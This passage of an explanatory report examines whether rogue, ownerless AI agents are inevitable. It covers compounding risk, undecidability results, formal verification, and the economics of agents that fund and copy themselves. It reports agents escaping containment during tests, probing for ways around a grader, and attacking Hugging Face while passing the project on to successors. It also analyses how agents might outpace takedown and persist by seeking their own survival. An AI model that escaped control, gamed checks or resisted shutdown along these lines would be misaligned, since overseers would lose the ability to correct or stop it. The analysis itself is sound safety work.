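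Boudry and the *Evolvable AI* team agree that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but disagree about how close it is. In their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious or irreversible damage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, they want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". If anything less would fail, their remedy faces Ball's objection that nobody can impose a rule on every developer.

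*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) presents a formal model of what partial control might achieve. In the model, humans penalise AI systems that pursue their own ends, and a strong enough penalty makes alignment the more successful trait even when it otherwise puts a system at a disadvantage. The penalty has to be larger if humans sometimes mistake one kind of system for the other. As a rough illustration, if they catch 80% of the self-directed systems but wrongly penalise 20% of the aligned ones, the penalty has only 60% of its intended effect. The model also includes systems that only look aligned and systems that copy themselves through channels humans do not control, and strong control may end up favouring these instead.

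### Nobody can recall published weights

Published weights stay available for good. Beyond that, the argument from diffusion assumes only that developers will keep publishing capable models and that somebody will run them without safeguards. Bengio expected falling hardware prices to make this affordable for any hacker.

Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that in a number of cases malicious users had already switched to open-source models after running into safeguards on Claude. One company's precautions may therefore push an attacker to another model rather than stop the attack.

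People who run an open-weight model escape its developer's monitoring, but they still have to pay for compute. Rob T. Lee, of the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, told Sabin that this puts "a clear leash" on a swarm of AI agents. An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked computers, costs its controller little to keep going, but a swarm also has to run large models. Ball agrees that the cost of compute limits how far AI agents can multiply, but he thinks it is the only natural limit and expects people to have to create most of the others.

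Once model weights have spread, claim 2 remains possible for as long as suitable hardware exists. But published weights do nothing until someone runs them, and they don't change unless someone trains them further. Whether an ownerless agent does serious harm therefore depends partly on how far published models lag behind those that defenders can use. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that AI companies were sending Washington competing plans and disagreed over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

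### How small risks add up

More developers, more published models and more years create more opportunities for something to go wrong. If each opportunity independently has a chance p of producing a rogue AI, the chance that at least one of n opportunities does so is 1−(1−p)^n. If the chance is 10% each year, the total chance reaches 88% after 20 years and more than 99% after 50. Someone can therefore think rogue AI is unlikely in any particular year and still expect it to happen eventually.

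The result changes if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the chance of rogue AI is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance of avoiding rogue AI forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which settles at about 81%. The total risk for all time is therefore about 19%, and more than half of it falls in the first year.

If an event is never certain in any single year, and each year's chance is independent of the others, the event is certain to happen eventually only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. A constant 10% chance meets this condition, but a chance that starts at 10% and halves every year adds up to only 20%. The sum is also infinite if the chance falls more slowly, to half its original level in the second year, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth. Even then, the probability that the event has happened would not pass 50% for about 500 years.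 An event can therefore be inevitable in this sense and still make little difference to a government planning for the next decade.

Unlike the mathematical impossibility results that some researchers cite, this argument for inevitability therefore depends on how the yearly risk changes in practice. Companies learn from incidents and improve their monitoring, which should reduce the risk from each agent. But they also run more agents and make them more capable, which can cancel out that reduction. Keeping the risk over 20 years down to 10% would require a yearly chance of about 0.5%, a twentieth of the figure in the first example.

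The total risk also depends on the assumption that each year's risk is independent. If alignment is equally likely to be manageable, with no risk at all, or hard, with a 20% risk every year, the chance in the first year is again 10%. But the total after 20 years is 49% instead of 88%, and it can never exceed 50%. Developers who use similar training methods and tests may well succeed or fail together in this way.

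Nobody has measured the yearly chance of an ownerless agent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and the 10% used here is also only an illustration. The formula also ignores how long events last, so it would count an agent that survived unaided for three days, although that would hardly satisfy claim 2. Accumulated risk matters most for claim 4, because people can recover from many smaller incidents but, by definition, not from a permanent loss of control.

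### What AI executives expect

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October 2026, reported that many top AI researchers and executives believed a major incident was inevitable, and that many insiders expected one within six to 12 months. It also reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. These executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI said that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

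The word "inevitable" in Curi's article links to Sabin's report on a more limited warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*, Amodei wrote of his "worry" that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He did not say that this was certain to happen.

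Several security specialists told Sabin that even this went too far. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, partly because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thought that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers.

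A major incident might not involve rogue AI. Curi's account covers both a swarm that escapes from a company's tests and a person who finds a harmful use for available models. For the second, Curi gave the example of a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. A larger attack of that kind could fulfil the insiders' prediction without any AI acting against its user's wishes. Even a swarm that escaped from a test might depend on its developer's hardware, as OpenAI's did in July, and it would then fall short of what claims 2 and 3 describe, however much damage it caused.

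Insiders deserve some deference because they see models before the public does, but they also have an interest in how people assign blame. If the public believes a disaster was bound to happen, it will put less blame on the company whose model caused it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept that some bad things will happen for the sake of the technology, according to ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*. His view is about how much harm people should tolerate, so it isn't evidence that the harm is unavoidable. The insiders will have been wrong about the timing if no major incident has occurred by October 2027, but Ball's prediction has no date and will be unaffected.

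## Do impossibility proofs show that misalignment is inevitable?

Some researchers go beyond the practical arguments for inevitability and claim a mathematical proof that advanced AI will be misaligned no matter how well its developers do their work. They rely on decades-old theorems about computation. The theorems are sound and limit what a safety test can do, but they don't imply that any AI will misbehave.

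### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program that searches for a whole number with some unusual property stops if it finds one, but runs forever if none exists. Running the program may not show whether it will finish, because a program that is still going after a year might finish tomorrow.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to check its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the answer was "halts" and halting if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

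Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost anything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property of behaviour, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. Computer scientists call such a property undecidable.

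"Never takes a forbidden action" is a property of this kind. Suppose the forbidden action is deleting a certain file, and somebody claims to have a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever do so. Anyone could then use the checker to solve the halting problem:

1. Choose any program P and an input for it.
2. Write a new program, Q, that runs P on that input in a simulation, where P cannot touch any real files.
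3. Add a final instruction to Q: when the simulation finishes, delete the file.
4. Ask the checker whether Q will ever delete the file.

Q deletes the file if and only if P halts, so the checker's answer about Q would reveal whether P halts. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Strictly speaking, these theorems apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that this helps little in practice, because even one megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states.

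In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and concluded that those about the limits of deduction, including Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. But they listed a claimed proof that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous and as holding only "under degenerate conditions".

### From "undecidable" to "inevitable"

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its main premise is that "misalignment is inevitable", and it offers a proof.

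They first claim that any AI with general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. They then cite Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a universal AI will come across such statements and have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. In their view, adding a second system to control the first does not help, because the second will be incomplete too. They conclude that nobody can force an AI to be fully aligned.

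However, a universal system can still be predictable. An ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, but it is easy to predict if it runs only a calculator program. An AI may have to guess about an unprovable statement in arithmetic, but a wrong guess need not harm anyone.

The formal proof, in the paper's *Supplementary Information*, concerns a different property, whether an agent's outputs eventually settle into a stable pattern. The researchers imagine an agent that simulates a program and whose outputs settle only if the program halts. A procedure that could always tell whether an agent's outputs settle would therefore solve the halting problem. This shows that stability is undecidable, but stability is different from alignment, because an agent could settle into doing harm or vary its answers forever without doing any.

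Even an impossibility proof about alignment itself would not show that misalignment is inevitable. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can verify the behavior of all programs, but people can still verify particular ones. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints "hello" and stops can see that it will never delete a file. The behavior of some individual programs can't be proved from a given set of axioms, but nobody has shown that every useful AI agent is one of these programs.

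Rice's theorem does not imply that some deployed program will misbehave, because a program may behave perfectly even if nobody can prove that it will. The theorem rules out a universal test for misalignment as well as for alignment, since both are non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour. If undecidability prevented people from knowing how any advanced AI would behave, they could not know that it would be misaligned either. The theorem also applies to word processors and payroll software, and nobody concludes from this that these programs must eventually harm their users.

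*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, a summary from the senior author's university, King's College London, puts the conclusion more modestly, as the impossibility of "perfect guaranteed alignment". In the version of their paper published in PNAS Nexus in April 2026, the researchers write that AI is unlikely to develop any intent to harm humanity, and that the main risk comes from people who misuse it. Their proof therefore gives little support to claim 3, that some ownerless AI will do serious harm, and still less to claim 4, that humanity will lose control for good.

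### Building systems that people can check

The contradiction in Turing's proof disappears if the checker may answer "don't know". Developers can then use only the programs that pass and rewrite the rest. They will reject some safe programs, but no unsafe program will pass.

Programmers can prove things about particular programs even when no method works for every program. To prove something about a program that repeats a series of steps, they usually need a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every repetition. Finding suitable invariants is undecidable in general, as Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues note in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, but people and AI models still find them for many programs. Researchers have even verified CompCert, a compiler, which is a complex program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves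 Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the field's major successes.

Melo and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. They accept that no test can establish whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that developers should build in guarantees from the start. If every component has a proven property, and every way of combining the components preserves it, then all of the infinitely many systems that can be built from them will have it too.

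Their simplest design adds a judge, a program that approves or rejects each of the AI's outputs. When the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. The system can therefore never send an output that the judge would reject, even if nobody understands how the AI works.

This guarantee has two conditions. First, the AI must always finish its computation, since the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A language model can meet this condition, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text and developers can cap the number of pieces. But an agent calls its model in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues would limit the total number of steps. Such a limit would have to cover an agent's successors too, since the project behind the attack on Hugging Face continued after each agent had used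 up its fixed budget.

Second, somebody has to write the judge. This is easy if the rule is never to delete a certain file, but nobody knows how to write a judge for human values, and Melo and colleagues leave that problem aside. A judge that checks outputs one at a time might also approve a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm.

### Why software is easier to verify than values

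A project by Anthropic and the software verification company Theorem illustrates how far proof can now go when the property to be proved is clear. In October 2026, they announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, Claude started from existing tests that try to crash a program by feeding it large numbers of inputs. It turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. When it found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

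A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again. But the checker cannot verify that people have specified the right property. The guarantees also hold only for the inputs and assumptions in each proof, and the project covered a restricted class of programs running in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

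A specification for "does not crash" needs to describe only the program and the machine that runs it, but one for "aligned with human values" must also cover what people want, which they disagree about, and what happens in the world after the AI acts. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve the way a medicine binds to a protein. The work may be harmless today and become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding. Examining the AI's code could not reveal this in advance. The code of a modern AI also explains little of its behaviour, which depends mostly on its weights.

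Developers can prove some things about an AI without defining human values. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that a company is serving customers the same model it submitted for testing. The proof doesn't show that the reply is true or harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that proving a reply took about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model normally. FlashProve's developers warned that their paper, their formal proof and the code that actually runs might not match exactly, which is a risk in any project of this kind.

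### When checking is possible but takes too long

Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that, even for computers with finite memory, verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete for a broad class of systems. A single counterexample shows that a system is unsafe, but in the hardest cases, every known way of proving that a system is safe takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Checking every input soon becomes infeasible, since a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

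Two premises turn this difficulty into a "trap". One is that a system counts as safe only if it would never cause a catastrophe on any possible input. The other is that people will demand ever lower risks as AI becomes more powerful. Yao borrows a formula from risk analysis for the second premise:

F × N^α ≤ k

F is how often a disaster happens, N is the number of people it kills, k is a constant, and α is at least 1. If α is 1, a disaster that kills ten times as many people may happen at most a tenth as often. As the potential damage grows without limit, the acceptable frequency approaches zero, and checking whether a system meets the standard becomes impractical.

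Yao argues that worst-case guarantees are needed because a capable, misaligned AI would search for the cases its developers had overlooked. This fear is reasonable, given that agents spent days looking for ways around OpenAI's grader. But it is a reason to consider every input to a given system, whereas the complexity result is about the systems that are hardest to check. Developers can try to build systems that are easier to check. The exception is a system designed to resist inspection, such as one Yao describes whose dangerous behaviour is hidden behind a cryptographic key.

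Yao's other calculations are less convincing. One assumes that only one of all possible behaviours is safe. Another is meant to show that safe neural networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible networks, so that training would almost never find one. This cannot be true in general. A network that firmly refuses every request will still refuse after a tiny change to its weights, at least over a limited range of inputs, so safe networks must occupy some volume. Such a network would be useless, though, and the hard part is finding one that is both safe and useful.

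Yao ends with three options: limit AI to what people can verify, accept some unprovable risk, or find designs that are safe by construction. The first and third options mean that, even on Yao's account, the outcome depends partly on what developers choose to build.

Großmann relies less on any single theorem and makes three separate claims:

- Alignment has no fixed target, because human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself.
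- Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee alignment across all the conditions an AI may meet in the open world.
- Even perfectly aligned systems could do harm together, through competition or feedback between AI, people and institutions.

The second claim comes closest to a proof of inevitability, but Großmann concedes that worst-case theorems do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify, and that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. The argument therefore also relies on scale, since even rare failures add up over many uses. This is a strong argument against relying on alignment alone, but it depends on the failure rate and the damage each failure does, neither of which follows from a theorem. The third claim does not require a rogue system.

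### Could misaligned AIs keep one another in check?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think people cannot eliminate misalignment and should make use of it instead. They propose an ecosystem of competing AI agents with different goals, which they call agentic neurodivergence. One agent might try to maximise overall welfare, another to follow moral rules and a third to seek the truth. People could then side with whichever agents were closest to human interests, and no single system would dominate.

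The mathematical case for this is that if agents fail independently, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, and it rises with every agent added. The proposal therefore works only if the remaining agents can stop the harmful one and are willing to try. A few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none alerted a human.

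The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the commercial models they studied gave such similar answers.

They tested the idea by having AI models debate ten ethical questions on subjects such as euthanasia, factory farming and universal basic income. In one set of debates, commercial models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok-2 argued with a human expert who tried to provoke them. In the other, open models argued among themselves, and the researchers told two of them to take contrarian or extreme positions. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or a run of repetitive turns. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, tracking shifts in meaning, complexity and emotional tone to detect when a model had changed its opinion.

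The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments formed no more than five clusters of similar meaning. The open models changed theirs often and formed more than 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as a source of resilience.

The results could equally suggest that a single extreme agent might win allies instead of being held in check, since two of the open models often agreed with the agents that the researchers had told to be subversive. The comparison is also confounded, because the open models faced two AI provocateurs and the commercial models faced one human. At most, the experiment shows that some models are easier to sway in a debate than others. It does not show whether a diverse group could stop an agent that had stolen login credentials or copied itself to another machine. It also could not test whether misalignment is inevitable,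 because the most subversive models were following instructions.

### A reason for several layers of defence

The theorems do show that there can be no universal safety test. Any single automatic test for every possible AI would sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer, however much computing power it used and however clever its designers were. A regulator could still require companies to submit only systems designed for verification, but most of today's AI agents would probably fail that requirement.

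Since no single test can catch everything, it makes sense to use several kinds of safeguard. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three share a weakness, such as relying on an AI to write down its plans honestly, as many as one in ten could get through.

Proofs can strengthen some of these layers even if nobody has verified the AI itself. For example, developers could prove that a sandbox's software never passes on a message without approval, which might prevent some escapes that exploit faulty code. Such a proof would not have prevented the incidents at Anthropic in which a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. If the proof assumed there was no connection, it would not have applied to that environment, and somebody would still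 have needed to check the connection.

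## Could an escaped AI keep itself running?

An agent that gets past every safeguard still needs computers to run on, and computers cost money. Claim 2, that some AI will keep running with no owner, therefore depends on whether an agent could cover its own costs and replace its copies as fast as people removed them. By late 2026 the best AI models had become good enough at freelance work to make this conceivable, but most of the publicly documented agents that tried to earn a living were losing money.

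### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, because an agent could acquire the four properties in their definition one at a time. Those properties are working unsupervised, paying its own costs, moving between computer systems and adapting to change.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with software tools, using a sponsor's accounts and compute | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
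| 2 | Earn, hold and spend enough money to cover its own costs | Whoever runs its computer shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies of itself elsewhere and pass on its memory and access to funds | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Test and adopt new strategies, tools and code when platforms or markets change | The same, except that the agent changes its tactics in response |

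From level 3 upwards, any single copy can be lost without ending the lineage. At level 4, a developer could launch an agent and leave it unattended, and it might keep running after the developer had lost interest or died. Qu and colleagues assume that even then the agent would keep the goal its developer had set and change only its methods.

An agent doesn't have to reach these levels in order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July handed their project on to successors without earning anything. An agent that stole all its compute could reach level 3 without passing through level 2. It would have less need to earn money, but it would need to hide more because the owners of the machines would have a reason to look for it.

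### Covering the costs

Level 2 begins at the break-even point:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C is its operating cost over the same period. C includes the cost of running the model, outside software, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run and attempts one $60 job a day, and clients pay only for work they accept. If they accept 2.5% of its jobs, it earns an average of $1.50 a day and soon runs out of money. If they accept 41.3%, it earns an average of $24.78 a day and just covers its costs.

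Both percentages are scores on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Qu and colleagues cited that figure in April 2026 as evidence that agents still struggled to do work worth paying for. But in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

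The new score weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that agents could not support themselves. But an agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt, because its income arrives unevenly. The agent in the illustration has an expected surplus of 78 cents a day but earns nothing on 59% of days. If it starts with $240, enough to last ten days without income, and each job succeeds or fails independently, it has about a 65% chance of eventually running out of money.

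### Why a benchmark score is not an income

Agents in the index are given projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients and persuade them to choose an unknown supplier. If the agent in the illustration won a job only every other day, its average income would fall to $12.39, about half its costs. Real clients also change their minds and ask for revisions. Qu and colleagues note that small errors early in a long task tend to build up, because agents often rely on their own earlier output.

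Identity checks are another obstacle. An agent is not a legal person, so it has trouble opening an ordinary bank account. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to use cryptocurrency, where whoever has the secret key controls the money. That limits an agent to clients and suppliers who accept cryptocurrency, unless a human helps it or it poses as a human.

Competition may be the most serious difficulty. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects agents to bid down the price of online gig work until it pays them only a "subsistence" wage. In the illustration, the agent would lose money if the price of a job fell from $60 to $58. Better models ease this problem but also worsen it, because a client who knows that an AI can do the job for $24 has little reason to pay an ownerless agent $60 instead of running the AI directly.

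The illustration also assumes a low running cost. Its $24 a day matches the figure of about a dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap model, but the 41.3% comes from Fable 5.2, one of the world's strongest models, working at high effort. Qu and colleagues noted that the field lacked thorough benchmarks measuring revenue and cost together. Fable 5.2's weights are also secret, so an agent that relied on the model would need Anthropic to keep serving it. An agent using an open-weight model wouldn't have that dependence, but Fable's score doesn't show how well such a model would do.

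Nobody knows whether running costs will rise or fall. Qu and colleagues note that the cost of running models has been falling rapidly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has discussed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that demand from AI systems could make compute ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. At ten times the cost, the agent in the illustration would need $240 a day. One $60 job a day would cover a quarter of that, even if clients accepted all of its work.

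Qu and colleagues accept that the economics are difficult, but argue that this can only delay self-funding agents. An agent might need only one narrow line of profitable work, or occasional profitable periods with enough savings to cover its costs in between. They mention an agent whose developer reported that it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, which would cover the costs in the illustration, but they don't say what the posts cost to produce.

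Ball points out that crime might pay better, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into illegal work its developer never intended. In an Anthropic simulation using older models, the value of what an agent could have stolen from financial software only slightly exceeded the cost of running it. Models have improved much since then, so the margin has probably grown. An agent that supported itself through crime would help make claim 3 true, that some ownerless AI will do serious harm, but its victims and the police would also have a reason to hunt it down.

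An agent might not need to earn money if somebody gave it enough. Running one at $24 a day costs $8,760 a year, which $175,200 invested at 5% would cover indefinitely. The wealthier of the would-be releasers Ball has met could presumably afford this for at least a few agents. Gifts and speculation have already supported some partly independent agents. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is the best known. According to Qu and colleagues, most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

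ITWeb is less cautious. Its article describes the gap between the July agents and a self-sovereign one as a matter of procurement, since a buyer can already get each of the four things such an agent needs. The article is right that the parts are available, but an agent assembled from them can spend money and still has to find customers.

### What happened when agents had to pay their own way

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Sigil Wen launched Conway, a platform for agents that would fund themselves. Its open-source agent, Automaton, was supposed to run continuously, improve its own code and reproduce without a human operator. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* quotes the project's central rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A profitable agent could create offspring, each with its own wallet and starting money, and any that earned nothing would "die". Wen presented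 the project as a contribution to safety, arguing that it was better to develop autonomous AI in the open than in secret.

MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said thousands of agents were already running and upgrading themselves, and were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to make money. These figures show interest and spending, but not whether any agent covered its costs.

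One detailed account suggests that at least some did not. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, a developer who writes as vmxd examined a project whose pitch closely matches Automaton's. Over 14 days on a real machine, the agent completed 276 of its goals, spent $39 and earned nothing. vmxd praised the engineering, including the messaging system between parent and child agents, but thought the premise was broken because completing goals had turned out to be a separate problem from finding someone to pay for the results.

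People seem to have made money from Conway more easily than its agents did. Enthusiasts launched a cryptocurrency named after it, and MEXC reported that the coin's total market value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. At least some of the agents also remained under their creator's control. In an update to the project's notes, Sigil Wen wrote about buying more servers for Conway's own cloud service. Any agent that ran only on those servers was at level 2 at best, because the servers' operator could switch it off.

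Later attempts have also gone badly. An AI agent writes the blog samiopenlife about its own finances and projects. The blog reports that in 79 days the agent earned only about 2% of what it spent. The agent had published 45 articles on one site and built a small platform where agents could comment on one another's work, but neither brought in money directly.

On iLands, another platform, agents have to pay for their own compute. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* put the number of agents there at over 89,000 in early October 2026, citing the company, and reported that 173 had gone dormant in September after running out of money. The rest were not necessarily profitable, since some may not have used up their money yet. An agent called Wren emailed a local newspaper in New York State, offering a 700-word article for $75. According to its log, on 29 September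 Wren had five days of resources left and had earned nothing. Another agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

These are scattered cases, and nobody has published the accounts of a representative sample of agents. The February results also came from weaker models than those available by the end of the year. They are evidence that ownerless agents were not already thriving in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

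### Copying faster than removal

An agent at level 2 is fragile because closing one account or turning off one machine can end it. Level 3 requires the agent to meet what Qu and colleagues call the persistence condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The first term is the rate at which new working copies appear, and the second is the rate at which people remove them. Copies that crash or run out of money also have to count as losses, even though nobody removed them.

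In a second illustration, a population of agents adds 10% a day and loses 12%, so it halves in about 35 days. If the two rates are swapped, it doubles in about the same time. After a year, 1,000 agents would become one or none in the first case and more than a million in the second. A small improvement in either side's speed can therefore decide the outcome.

Copying also costs money, so persistence is much harder than breaking even. Suppose each new copy needs $240 to get started. The agent in the first illustration, with a surplus of 78 cents a day, would take about 308 days to save that much, so a population of such agents would grow by only about 0.3% a day. For the population to grow by 10% a day, each agent would need a surplus of $24 a day, and clients would have to accept 80% of its jobs. As the population grew, competition among the agents for work would push their pay down further.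 Stolen compute would make copying cheaper, though the theft might help investigators find the copies sooner.

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments could prevent self-sovereign agents through central control. They reply that such control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across several providers or countries. Ball similarly expects swarms to divide themselves among dozens of cloud companies, which would make the swarms very hard to dismantle. Qu and colleagues have a fair point if they mean that controls will miss some agents. But under the persistence condition, the population still dies out if people consistently remove copies faster than new ones appear. It then returns only if somebody releases another agent or another one escapes.

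It is also easier to keep an agent from meeting this condition when there are few copies. Suppose the population grows by 10% a day and responders can find and remove 120 copies a day, however many exist. They would remove 12% of a population of 1,000, which would shrink, but only 6% of a population of 2,000, which would keep growing. The tipping point is 1,200 copies, and a population of 1,000 left alone would pass it in two days.

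### How spread could become irreversible

*Sovereign Agents* focuses on the danger that agents might pass such a point. Ben Hayum published the report in autumn 2026 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It begins with the incidents of the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie cel mai mare pericol*, Hayum calls those agents "persistent", meaning that they went beyond their limits while pursuing a task. A sovereign agent would pursue its own survival indefinitely, and could obtain compute, copy itself across networks and resist attempts to shut it down.

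Hayum describes three ways in which an agent could become sovereign:

- Somebody tells it to survive.
- Somebody gives it a task so long or so difficult that it never ends.
- It concludes that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its task.

Automaton is close to the first case, since its creators designed it to exist only as long as it pays its own way. The July agents, many of which had impossible tasks, were close to the second. They might have continued for much longer if they had had no budget limit and some way to pay for compute. The third case is instrumental convergence, for which the July attack offered only mixed evidence.

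This definition of sovereignty differs from Ball's. Hayum's sovereign agent aims to survive, while an agent that Qu and colleagues would call self-sovereign might keep itself running only because its developer set it to earn money. This affects how hard an agent would be to stop. The money-earning agent might shut down when its business fails, whereas one that aims to survive would have a reason to try something else.

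Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) reports Hayum's argument that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, nothing could stop them, and the loss of control could be irreversible. A varied population of increasingly intelligent agents might then become a permanent part of society. Some might attack critical infrastructure, and some might train more capable successors. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* describes the infrastructure only as hard to detect, which is much easier for an agent to achieve than making it untraceable.

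Variety matters because a fix that removes one kind of agent may leave others unaffected, and secrecy matters because people cannot switch off a machine they cannot find. But every agent runs on physical chips that somebody owns and supplies with electricity, so whether it stays untraceable depends on how well it hides and how well people search, and either may improve. A separate paper with the same title, *Sovereign Agents* (2026), proposes that sovereignty is a matter of degree, set by "infrastructural hardness", meaning how far the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse. On that view, an agent could gradually become harder to remove, with no single moment at which people lose control.

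Agents might train their own successors, but this would take far more money than the rest of the argument requires. An agent that earns money from odd jobs could hardly pay for the chips needed to train a leading model from scratch. It might fine-tune a published model cheaply, or a large and wealthy swarm might pool its funds, but the agents would first have to earn enough to keep themselves running.

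Hayum acknowledges that the agents of February 2026 had limited abilities, but stresses how much they have improved since. The AI blogger Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, quotes the report's forecast: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." "Possible" is weaker than Ball's "inevitable". Hayum also makes eight recommendations, most aimed at keeping such agents from arising or spreading.

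Removing every running copy might not stop an escaped AI permanently, because weights stored on a disk need no income and somebody could start them up again years later.

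## Could rogue AI still be prevented?

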